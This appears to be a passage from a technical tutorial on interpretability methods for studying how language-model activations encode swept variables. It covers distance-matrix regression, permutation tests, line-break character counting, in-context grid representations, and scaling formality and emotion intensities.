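$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 31 & 56 \\ 0 & 0 & 31 & 56 \\ 31 & 31 & 0 & 87 \\ 56 & 56 & 87 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Across the six pairs, the correlation between the two distances is exactly zero. In an ordinary sweep with one unit, they would tend to rise together, because numbers that are far apart often differ in more digits.

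The researcher then measures the distance $D_{ij}$ between the activations for each pair of prompts and fits

$$D_{ij} = b_0 + b_1 M_{ij} + b_2 S_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The weight $b_1$ is the increase in activation distance per degree when the spelling difference is fixed, and $b_2$ is the increase per character when the temperature difference is fixed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's activations have three coordinates. The first is the temperature in Celsius divided by 100. The second is 0 for the number 30 and 1 for the number 86, and the third is 0 for Celsius and 0.5 for Fahrenheit. The distances are then

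$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.12 & 0.59 & 1.15 \\ 1.12 & 0 & 1.05 & 0.75 \\ 0.59 & 1.05 & 0 & 1.42 \\ 1.15 & 0.75 & 1.42 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation for 30°C is almost twice as far from the activation for 86°F, which is the same temperature, as from the one for 30°F. A researcher who looked only at nearest neighbours might conclude that the model does not encode temperature, even though the first coordinate contains it exactly. In the regression, surface distance explains 81% of the variance in $D$ and conceptual distance explains 14%.

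A real experiment needs many more values. Using every whole number from 0 to 100 in both units gives 202 prompts and 20,301 pairs. In 101 of those pairs, the number is the same and the unit differs. Only eight pairs express exactly the same temperature, from 0°C and 32°F to 35°C and 95°F, but many others are close. The researcher can also replace $S$ with separate matrices for digits, unit, number of tokens and frequency to see which matters.

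The result depends on the scale of the conceptual distance. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the logarithmic distance with the plain difference between numbers, their two distances together explained 57% of the variance, down from 73%. If the chosen scale is wrong, the surface term can pick up part of the concept's effect. For instance, if the model compresses large numbers, a linear $M$ will not capture the compression, and digit count, which grows with the logarithm, will explain some of it. It is best to try several conceptual scales before interpreting $b_2$.

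### Why the regression needs a permutation test

Standard regression software treats the 20,301 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 202 activations. Each activation is in 201 pairs, so one unusual prompt changes 201 distances. The usual standard errors are therefore much too small, and a chance pattern can appear highly significant.

A permutation test takes this dependence into account. The researcher leaves the activation distances alone and shuffles the labels of the prompts, so that 30°C might take the place of 71°F. In matrix terms, this means applying one random reordering to both the rows and the columns of $M$. Shuffling the 20,301 entries separately would be wrong, because it would destroy the dependence between pairs that share a prompt. After each shuffle, the researcher repeats the regression and records the result. If $k$ of $N$ shuffles give a conceptual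 effect at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{N + 1}.$$

When the regression includes more than one distance, a plain shuffle of $M$ also breaks its relationship with $S$. To test whether the concept matters beyond the spelling, the researcher can first predict $M$ from $S$ with a linear fit and keep the residuals, the part of $M$ that $S$ can't predict. The researcher then shuffles the rows and columns of the residual matrix, leaving $D$ and $S$ unchanged. For this test, the $t$-statistic (the weight divided by its standard error) measures strength better than the weight alone.

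The four-prompt example is too small for such a test. Four prompts have only 24 orders, and swapping 30°C with 86°F leaves $M$ unchanged, so at least two orders give the real result. Even if the concept's effect were perfect, the p-value couldn't fall below 1/12, or about 0.08.

Marjieh and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling pairs of numbers, which gave a 95% interval of 72.5 to 72.6% for the 73% figure. The interval is so narrow partly because the 1,000 numbers form about half a million pairs. It shows that the choice of pairs hardly matters, but not how the result would change with another range of numbers or another wording of the question. Resampling the numbers themselves, each with all its pairs, would be a stricter check.

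### When frequency can't be separated from size

No regression can separate two properties that always change together. Cacioli's estimate that a number's frequency falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$ has an awkward consequence. If it held exactly, the difference between the log frequencies of two numbers would be

$$|\log f_i - \log f_j| = 0.77\,|\log i - \log j|.$$

The matrix of frequency distances would then be 0.77 times the matrix of logarithmic size distances, so the two would explain the same variance.

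Only exceptions to the rule, such as round numbers, can distinguish the two explanations. If the correlation between the two distances is 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated distances, so the researcher needs either a large effect or many exceptions. Oversampling round numbers and their immediate neighbours provides more exceptions.

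A second unit can provide more exceptions. 100°F is a round number, but 37.8°C, the same temperature, is not. If frequency causes a bump in the curve, the bump should appear at 100 in the Fahrenheit sweep but not at 37.8 in the Celsius sweep. The relevant frequency may be that of the whole phrase rather than the number, since "30" is common everywhere but "30°F" is not.

Some concepts are hard to separate from frequency in text. Recent years appear more often than distant ones, and writing a year in words or naming it through an event doesn't change how often people write about that period. The researcher can remove the link with frequency by assigning arbitrary words to positions on a scale within the prompt, but this tests what the model can build from context instead of what it learned about years. Otherwise, the researcher should report how much variance date and frequency explain separately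 and how much they share. If most of it is shared, the researcher can't tell whether the curve is ordered by date or by frequency.

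## How can a variable be swept when the prompt never states it?

A prompt can leave a value unstated but give the model enough information to compute it, whereas the prompts about popes and treaties required the model to recall the missing value from training. In "It was 20 degrees at dawn and it's ten degrees warmer now", the current temperature is 30, but the number 30 never appears. A prompt that starts at 40 degrees and falls by ten gives the same temperature from a different starting number. By writing many such prompts for each value, a researcher can average out much of the effect of the specific tokens.

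Researchers usually use a program to label such prompts. The program can calculate any quantity from the text, but the model may calculate a different one.

### Counting characters in a line

The character-count study by Gurnee and colleagues, first published in October 2025, is the most detailed example. Emails, court rulings and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break in such text, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these is written in the text, and tokens aren't labelled with their lengths.

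Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, for line widths $k = 15, 20, \ldots, 150$. The variable was the number of characters since the last break, including the current token. One passage gives many values, because the count rises with every token and resets at each break. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to all the widths and predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line, so it must have been estimating something close to this count.

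The twisting, six-component curve described earlier comes from averaging the activations over all tokens with the same count. Each average covers many different words, so no particular word can explain the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also described the curve in terms of features. A separate network had learned a dictionary of 10 million features, each a direction in activation space, and could approximate any of Haiku's activations as a sum of a few features. Ten of the features rise and fall smoothly with the character count. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so two are active at most counts. The ranges get wider as the count increases. When they rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

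Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. The first was the deletion described earlier, and the researchers compared its effect with that of deleting the same number of random dimensions. The second replaced one count with another. In a passage wrapped at 50 characters, the last line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop and so doesn't fit. They changed the activation $a$ to

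$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$. They did this at the last two tokens, in three early layers. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve.

Before getting these results, Gurnee and colleagues tried to understand the behaviour with probes and interventions alone, which they admit went badly. They probed for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and began with probes that look for a single direction. They didn't know that they needed to separate line width from character count, or that the model represents line width only at line breaks. They found the right variables through the learned features, but only after testing those features on the rewrapped prose.

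A researcher can reduce this risk by labelling every token with several candidate variables, such as characters so far, tokens so far, line width and characters remaining. The program can calculate all of them from the same text, and the researcher needs to record the activations only once.

### What else changes with the count

Low counts occur more often than high ones in natural text. A line 15 characters wide never reaches a count of 16, and only the widest lines reach 150. If every width gets the same amount of text, a count of 10 occurs about 75 times as often as a count of 150, so the average for 150 is much noisier.

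The averages also come from lines of different widths. Under the same assumption, the lines that contribute to the average for a count of 10 have a mean width of about 56 characters. The mean width is 123 for a count of 100 and 150 for a count of 150. Some of the features depend on line width, so a bend at the high end of the curve could partly reflect width. Gurnee and colleagues show three features that respond between roughly 20 and 45 characters. One is active at every width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on tokens near the end of the line. To check for an effect of width, a researcher could use only widths from 80 to 150 and counts up to 75, which all of these lines reach, and give each width equal weight.

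Low counts have a different bias. A word starts a new line because it didn't fit on the previous one, so the words at the start of lines are longer than average. The model has features that reflect this too, by tracking how much space was left on the previous line.

The character count restarts on every line, so it has little connection with a token's position in the whole prompt but correlates closely with the number of tokens since the last line break. The model uses this correlation. Gurnee and colleagues traced the count to attention heads, the units within a layer that each move information between positions. The heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens in the line by an average token length of about four characters, then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Together, five of these heads predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

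The correction is evidence that the model tracks characters and not just tokens, but a sweep can test this more directly. A line can reach 40 characters in eight long tokens or twelve short ones. If the activations for the two cases coincide, position on the curve depends on the number of characters. If the activations for the twelve-token lines lie further along the curve, position also depends partly on the number of tokens.

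The label "characters since the last line break" fits what the model computes in ordinary prose, but it can be wrong for other text. In files that record changes to source code, for example, a line's real content can start after the string "@@". When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length, some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

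### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

A prompt can also determine a variable through many pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers, such as "533,460,689,432". They drew the numbers from a normal distribution and varied its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that produced the list.

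The researchers kept the numbers between 0 and 999, because the model has a single token for each of these. They read the activations at the commas, so the token was the same at every position they read. A mean of 500 can produce a list that never contains the number 500. One sweep varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 with the spread fixed at 100, and the other varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations traced a smooth, clearly curved line in each sweep, and the two lines were at right angles to each other. Several models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar shapes.

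The average of a list of only 100 numbers typically differs from the true mean by 10 when the spread is 100, and by 20 when the spread is 200. The model can respond only to the numbers in the list, so the list's average may be a better label than the mean the researcher chose. Averaging over many lists removes most of this error from the centroids, but not from the scatter around them.

The average of the whole list can also be the wrong label. Sarfati and colleagues gave a model 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. After 100 numbers from the new distribution, the average of the whole list was only about 336. The model's predictions moved to the new mean much faster than this average did, although their spread took about 300 tokens to settle. The model seems to give more weight to recent numbers, at least after an abrupt change. A researcher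 should therefore keep the distribution constant within each list and read every list at the same point, after the predictions have settled.

It is less certain that the model computes the mean itself. A linear classifier could pick the right mean out of nine with 87% accuracy at the first layer, compared with 11% for guessing. Attention could produce much of this accuracy by averaging the vectors of the preceding numbers. As a baseline, a researcher can average the stored vectors for the numbers in each list and plot the results. If they form the same curve, the model may have done little more than average the vectors.

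### Varying two variables together

With one curve for the mean and another for the spread, it is tempting to predict every other combination by adding them. For a starting point of $\mu_0 = 500$ and $\sigma_0 = 100$, the additive prediction is

$$\tilde{c}(\mu, \sigma) = c(\mu, \sigma_0) + c(\mu_0, \sigma) - c(\mu_0, \sigma_0),$$

where $c$ is the centroid for a given mean and spread. Sarfati and colleagues fitted smooth curves through the two sets of centroids, predicted the rest of the grid in this way and compared the predictions with centroids from real lists. The predictions failed to match the real grid. The researchers suggest that the effects of the mean and the spread may interact in a nonlinear way.

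The averaging baseline shows how easily this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a model stores the number $n$ at a point on a circle that goes round once every 1,000 numbers, and represents a list by averaging its points. For a normal distribution, the average is

$$e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}\,(\cos \omega\mu,\ \sin \omega\mu), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{1000}.$$

The mean sets the angle, and the spread sets the distance from the centre because widely scattered numbers partly cancel out. The table gives the positions for two means and two spreads, with the circle rotated so that a mean of 500 lies on the horizontal axis.

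| | Spread 100 | Spread 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 500 | (0.82, 0) | (0.45, 0) |
| Mean 700 | (0.25, 0.78) | (0.14, 0.43) |

The additive prediction for the last cell is $(-0.11, 0.78)$, which is 0.43 away from the correct position. Moving the mean from 500 to 700 covers a distance of 0.97 when the spread is 100 but only 0.53 when it is 200. The two curves still meet at right angles at the starting point, so right angles alone don't show that two variables combine by addition.

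A factorial design is one that includes every combination of the chosen values of two variables. The smallest has four cells, and its interaction is

$$c(\mu_1, \sigma_1) - c(\mu_1, \sigma_0) - c(\mu_0, \sigma_1) + c(\mu_0, \sigma_0),$$

which is zero if the effects are additive. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between values and sentence contexts, with a second variable in place of the context. Two separate sweeps that cross at one point can't reveal it, however many values they contain, because they never change both variables at once.

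For example, a full grid of nine means and seven spreads has 63 cells, compared with 15 for two crossing sweeps. When the full grid is too large to run, a researcher can run both sweeps in detail and add a coarse grid of three means and three spreads, which is enough to measure the interaction across the range. Every cell should have the same number of prompts, so that the two variables are uncorrelated. If the interaction is large, fitting a surface to the whole grid is better than reporting a single "mean curve", since that curve would look different at another spread.

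Extreme combinations at the corners of a grid can break the design. Sarfati and colleagues moved any number outside the range 0 to 999 to the nearest limit. With a mean of 500 and a spread of 200, this affects about 1% of the numbers. With a mean of 700 and the same spread, it affects almost 7%, nearly all of which become 999, and the distribution is no longer normal. If a grid includes that corner, part of the apparent interaction between mean and spread could come from the limit. Written variables have the same problem, such as when a grid of temperature and weather includes snow at 35 degrees Celsius.

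One pair of variables in the line-break study does seem to combine additively. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from late in the model for each number of characters remaining and, separately, for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately. When they added the two averages for every pair of values from 1 to 15, a plane separated the pairs where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

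These combinations were built by addition and not each measured, so their neat separation doesn't by itself show that the model adds the two effects. Better evidence comes from real text, where the same plane ranked a random token that precedes a line break above a random other token 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word, and others may come from an interaction between the two effects that the sum leaves out.

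### Words that get their positions from context

Ordinary words can stand for positions that exist only within the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving one cell up, down, left or right at each step. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting sequence of words, with no mention of a grid, rows or columns.

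After enough steps, the average activations for the 16 words formed a grid in the first two principal components at layer 26. When the words were arranged on a ring instead, their activations formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were far apart on one ring, but their activations were close together at layer 6 and became almost opposite by layer 26. The early layers reflected the words' usual meanings, while the later ones reflected their places on the ring.

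This is the strongest available way to separate a value from the token that expresses it, because the researcher decides which word gets which position. But a single random arrangement may put related words side by side, so *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) draws a new arrangement for each of 200 trials. If every trial uses the same 16 words, each word would occupy each position 12.5 times on average.

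The researcher should measure the distances between the 16 words within each trial, then average those distances over trials for each pair of positions. Averaging the activations for each position could lose the grid's shape, because nothing in a walk shows which corner is the top left and the model could represent the grid in a different orientation each time. With averaged distances, the similarity between words like "apple" and "orange" is spread evenly over the grid, because it falls on a different pair of positions each time.

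Words that already have a strong order are harder to reassign. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict the new neighbours well. A researcher who plotted only the first two components would have missed the new ring.

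*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) further loosens the link between word and position by assigning several words to each hidden position. At each step of a walk over these positions, the model sees one of the current position's words, chosen at random. The researcher can then check whether words that share a position end up close together in the model's activations.

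A walk on a word grid also visits some words more often than others. A word in one of the four central cells has four neighbours and a corner word has two, so a long walk visits the central word twice as often. Park and colleagues found that their grids were wider in the middle and narrower at the edges, and they attribute this to the number of visits. They averaged over the last 50 tokens, where a typical corner word appears only about twice. A longer window includes more visits, but also earlier activations from when the model had seen less of the grid. Visits are even on a ring because every word has two neighbours. On a grid, the researcher can run several walks with the same arrangement and use an equal number of visits to each word.

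### A map or a list of neighbours?

Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to predict the next word. Arditi offers a simpler explanation in ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. The next word in a walk is always a neighbour of the current one, so this rule gives valid answers without a representation of the grid. The first head in the pair copies information from each word to the one after it, which mixes every word's activation with that of a neighbour.

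To test whether such mixing could produce the grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the 32 heads that most strongly copy from the previous word destroyed the grid and cut accuracy from about 90% to about 30%. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy to about 40% but left the grid in place, so a clear grid is not enough for accurate predictions.

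Local mixing can look like a global map. For example, 16 words in a ring could each start with a vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, and then have half of each neighbour's original vector added. Neighbouring words are then 1 apart, words two steps apart are 1.58 apart, and words three to eight steps apart are all 1.73 apart. On a true circle, opposite words would be about five times as far apart as neighbours. PCA still draws a ring because that is the flat arrangement that best fits the local similarities.

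The distances in the full activation space are therefore more informative than the plot. If they stop growing after two steps on the grid, one round of mixing could explain the shape. If they keep growing, either the model has a wider map or several layers have mixed the words repeatedly. Another check is to end each prompt with the same short phrase before the word, as in "The next word is apple". The preceding token is then the same for all 16 words, so copying from it can't create a grid there.

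Arditi acknowledges that his model is a simplification. Real attention heads transform the information they copy, and simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though the copying heads are active from the start.

*Belief or Circuitry* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model both copies and infers the overall structure. They alternated stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk over the same 16 words. With equal amounts of both, the average activations contained a grid and a ring in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying alone would produce a single blend of the two, but confirming this would require a simulation like Arditi's, with neighbours from both shapes. Their numerical score for the ring is also less convincing than the plots. It compares the distances between neighbours with the overall scatter, and lower is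 better, but it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones.

They also took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended on the same word. In the late layers, this made the model favour the grid neighbours, including ones that had never followed that word in the ring prompt. But the inserted activation came from a prompt full of grid steps, and by the late layers it may already have contained a prediction copied from them. Their steering experiment avoids part of this problem because it adds one general direction from ring to grid. This recovered 45% of the difference in predictions, while random directions had almost no effect, but it was much less effective for individual steps that weren't in the prompt.

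A harder task can test whether a model has learned the layout of the words or only which words are neighbours. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that the geometry forms as the walk gets longer, but that models often can't use it flexibly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether Qwen3 models can name the word two steps to the right of a given word. Recalling which word came next isn't enough to answer. The prompt includes worked examples because the walk alone doesn't define "right". Accuracy fell substantially when these examples lacked their walks or their questions, or when their answers were random. Shuffling the walks in the final question lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the models had learned much of the layout from the examples.

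## How can intensities without a unit be put on a scale?

No instrument measures how formal, left-leaning or angry a sentence is, so a researcher who wants to vary one of these qualities continuously first has to assign values to it. The table lists four common ways to do this and the surface confounds that each tends to introduce.

| Way of grading | Likely confound | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of existing texts | Length, topic, closing punctuation | Match the texts on length and topic |
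| Comparisons of texts in pairs | Whatever is easiest to see side by side, such as length | Show each pair in both orders, with texts of equal length |
| Ladders of words, such as "warm, hot, scorching" | Rare words, words with more tokens | Repeat with a second ladder |
| Rewrites by another language model | That model's stock phrases and habits | Fit the shape on one model's rewrites and test it on another's |

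### Ratings of existing texts

Bhalla and colleagues studied formality with 1,000 items from Pavlick and Tetreault's 2016 study of online communication, and report that the activations form a line. These texts follow no template, so anything that tends to accompany formality varies with it. Length is an obvious candidate, because Bhalla and colleagues also report a line for the lengths of 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, in the same model and layer. If the more formal items are longer, the formality line may partly reflect length. Repeating the analysis with items of equal length would show how much of the line remains.

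The activations are read at the last token, which is usually a full stop in a formal message but might be "!!" or "lol" in an informal one. Adding the same closing sentence to every item removes this difference.

An average rating can also hide disagreement between raters. On a formality scale from 1 to 7, a text that every rater scores 4 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and the other half 7. A researcher should keep the individual ratings and set the disputed texts aside, because those texts are not examples of moderate formality.

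### Turning comparisons into scores

People often find it easier to say which of two sentences is more formal than to give either one a number. The Bradley–Terry model converts such choices into scores. It gives each text $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. Take three sentences:

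- A: "send me that file when u can"
- B: "Can you send me the file?"
- C: "I would be grateful if you could forward the file."

Suppose judges call B more formal than A 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and C more formal than B 90% of the time, or 9 to 1. The differences in score are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. With A set to 0, the scores are 0, 1.10 and 3.30. The model predicts that judges will pick C over A with odds of 27 to 1, or 96% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, a single score per sentence doesn't describe their choices, perhaps because they look at different things in different pairs.

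The step from B to C is twice the step from A to B because the judges agreed more about it, which doesn't show that formality changed twice as much. The ratio also depends on the assumed formula. If we replace the logistic curve with a normal distribution, as some scaling methods do, the same percentages give a ratio of 1.9. If every judge picks C over B, the odds are infinite and no finite score fits best, so the set needs neighbouring texts close enough for judges to disagree about.

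A language model can make the comparisons needed to build a scale. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities it would prefer (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They compared every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons in total, so that a bias towards the first option would cancel out. They then converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of being chosen by ten. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

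These scores correlated at 0.71 with how strongly each activity activated a direction for "blissful", and at −0.74 with how strongly it activated a direction for "hostile". But the activities came from eight categories, including helpful, neutral and unsafe ones, and differences between categories could produce most of these correlations. A prompt set that varies preference continuously would need activities that differ in appeal within one category.

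### Word ladders and rewrites

A ladder of words keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, as in "The water was {word}", but the words can differ in more than intensity. "Scorching" is rarer than "hot" and may take more tokens. Bhalla and colleagues used a ladder from "freezing" to "burning" to track steering, which works for outputs, but its words would be awkward as stimuli because "nice", in the middle, also expresses approval. In their ladder for age, "elderly" is more polite than "old".

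Adverbs of degree allow a better control, because a researcher can combine the same ones ("slightly", "fairly", "very" and "extremely") with both "angry" and "calm". Going from "slightly" to "extremely" should raise the anger in the first set and lower it in the second. Any movement in the activations that the two sets share must come from the adverbs or from strength in general.

For political slant, Bhalla and colleagues used GPT-5 to write variations on a synthetic 2024 dataset by Jones. They describe the resulting geometry only as one-dimensional and continuous. When they grouped learned features by which ones tend to be active together, without using labels, one group corresponded to political bias. The texts therefore vary systematically, but the variation could be in slant or in the phrases GPT-5 habitually uses for each slant. Testing on human-written texts would help separate the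 two.

One advantage of rewriting texts over collecting them is that every topic can appear at every level of slant. If the model rewrites each source text at every level, including the one it started from, the researcher can subtract each source's average.

On a political scale from left to right, texts at both ends tend to express stronger opinions than those in the middle. If the activations follow a curve along this scale, the curve may reflect strength of opinion. Strongly worded centrist texts would test this, because they should resemble texts at the ends in strength and texts in the middle in slant.

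Sofroniew and colleagues also used generated text. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. The resulting directions still responded to content unrelated to emotion. To correct this, they took a set of emotionally neutral conversations and removed from the directions the principal components that explained half the variance in their activations. The same correction could remove part of the concept if it were used for formality, because every neutral text has some degree of formality.

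### Emotions on two scales

Psychologists often describe emotions with two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Several studies from 2026 compare these scales with activations.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct synthetic short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked how strongly each of six emotions applied, from 0 to 10. They weighted each answer by the probability that the model gave it,

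$$y = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i\,p(i),$$

which gives a rating between 0 and 1. In separate runs without the question, they recorded the activation at the last token of the story so far. They trained linear probes on 2,500 stories, using the activations at layer 9, and tested them on 500 others. The typical error was 0.09, or about one point on the ten-point scale.

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a short account of this study, takes the accuracy of the probes as a sign that the model's answers reflect what it represents while reading. That is reasonable, but the ratings and the activations come from the same model, so their agreement can't show that a story is as sad as the model rates it. Human data give the ratings some support, since distances between the six emotions computed from the ratings correlated at 0.93 with distances from human judgments of valence and arousal. Distances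 computed from activations correlated at 0.92 with those from the ratings. Both figures are less precise than they look because six emotions give only 15 distances.

As a control, Bigelow and colleagues tested a set of six arbitrary concepts that they did not expect to have a clear structure. The probe error rose only to 0.11, and the correlation between the two sets of distances was still 0.71. Accurate probes are therefore weak evidence that a group of concepts forms a meaningful space.

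The maps use only the 1,000 sentences with the highest rating for each emotion. This suits a comparison between emotions but leaves out most of the moderate sentences that a sweep from slightly sad to very sad would need. The averaged rating also has the same weakness as an average over human raters, because complete certainty in a 5 and an even split between 0 and 10 both give 0.5.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with the categories in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They computed the difference between each emotion's mean activation and the neutral mean. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal from −1 to 1, and looked for directions among the principal components that matched these ratings. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87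 for arousal. With human ratings as the target, the arousal correlation rose to 0.95.

Fitting several components to only 27 emotions makes high correlations easier to reach, so Sun and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the valence and arousal directions to 44,728 single words. The correlation with human ratings reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word can't convey. If so, prompts that vary arousal need to be full sentences.

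They also report that the emotions form a circle. They measure this by dividing the mean distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of that distance, which gives 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83. By this measure, the emotions in Llama are somewhat ring-like, but those in Qwen3-14B are not.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that the same emotion labels form a V in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with neutral near the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. They describe the curvature as modest and say a linear model approximates the structure well. They kept only the comments whose emotion the model classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so mild or ambiguous examples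 probably had less influence on the shape.

A V shape makes sense if strong emotions of either kind are more arousing than weak ones. The steering results from Sun and colleagues fit this explanation. Pushing activations towards pleasant raised the arousal of the model's text by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and pushing them towards unpleasant raised it by 0.22. A sweep from "miserable" through "neutral" to "delighted" could therefore bend because arousal falls and then rises, even if valence lies on a straight line. Keeping arousal constant, for example by moving from "gloomy" to "contented", would separate the effect of valence from that of arousal.

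### Moving intensity through a number

Another design keeps the wording fixed and varies the intensity of the situation by changing a number. Sofroniew and colleagues used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. They read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. According to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, activation of the "afraid" direction rose and activation of the "calm" direction fell as the dose became life-threatening.

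In a related prompt, only the first digit of the dose changed, from 1000 to 8000 mg, so the digit count stayed the same. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon. This is good evidence that the response depends on what the dose means and not only on the digits.

The token at which activations are read affects what the sweep measures. Across eight other prompts, emotion activations at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. So the colon is a good place to measure how much alarm the reply will express, but the danger of the situation may be clearer at an earlier token.

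In these prompts, a larger number always means more danger. A second template, such as "There is a bear {X} metres from our tent", can reverse the relation. If the activation of "afraid" rises with the dose and falls with the distance, the size of the number can't explain both.

The template gives doses in milligrams, which is not a unit of fear. Doses of 200 and 400 mg are both safe and may produce nearly the same activation, while raising the dose from 4,000 to 8,000 mg may change the activation a lot. The dose puts the prompts in order of danger, but we don't know the function that relates dose to danger.

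### What a change of scale leaves intact

For many questions about shape, the researcher doesn't need to know that function. Let $\phi(t)$ be the activation at intensity $t$, and replace each label $t$ with $u = h(t)$, where $h$ is any smooth function whose slope is always positive. The activation as a function of the new label is

$$\psi(u) = \phi\!\left(h^{-1}(u)\right), \qquad \psi'(u) = \frac{\phi'(t)}{h'(t)}.$$

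As $u$ increases, $\psi$ passes through the same points as $\phi$ in the same order. Only the distance covered per unit of the label changes. Under the definition Modell uses, the manifold is this set of points, so it stays the same.

For example, relabelling the half circle $(\cos \pi t, \sin \pi t)$ with $u = t^2$ leaves the curve unchanged but moves the point labelled 0.5 from 90 degrees to 127 degrees. The speed with respect to $u$ is twice the original speed at $t = 1/4$ and half of it at $t = 1$.

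An ordered set of texts can therefore test whether a representation is straight or curved, but not whether its spacing is even or logarithmic. Suppose that four levels of formality lie on a straight line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the researcher labels them 1, 2, 3 and 4, formality appears evenly spaced. If the labels are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the spacing appears logarithmic, although the activations haven't changed. Durations don't have this problem, because an hour is 60 minutes no matter who labels the prompts. Bradley–Terry scores allow a different meaningful comparison, between distances in the model and how reliably judges tell the texts apart.

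With such labels, a linear probe can score a curve higher than a straight line. If the activations lie on a straight line but the position of label $t$ is $t^2$, the probe reaches an $R^2$ of $15/16 \approx 0.94$ for evenly spread labels, below the half circle's 0.986. Bigelow and colleagues followed their probes with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function between the prediction and the label. This corrects for uneven spacing, but it would give both the straight line and the half circle a score of 1. The three-centroid test for a bend avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the labels.

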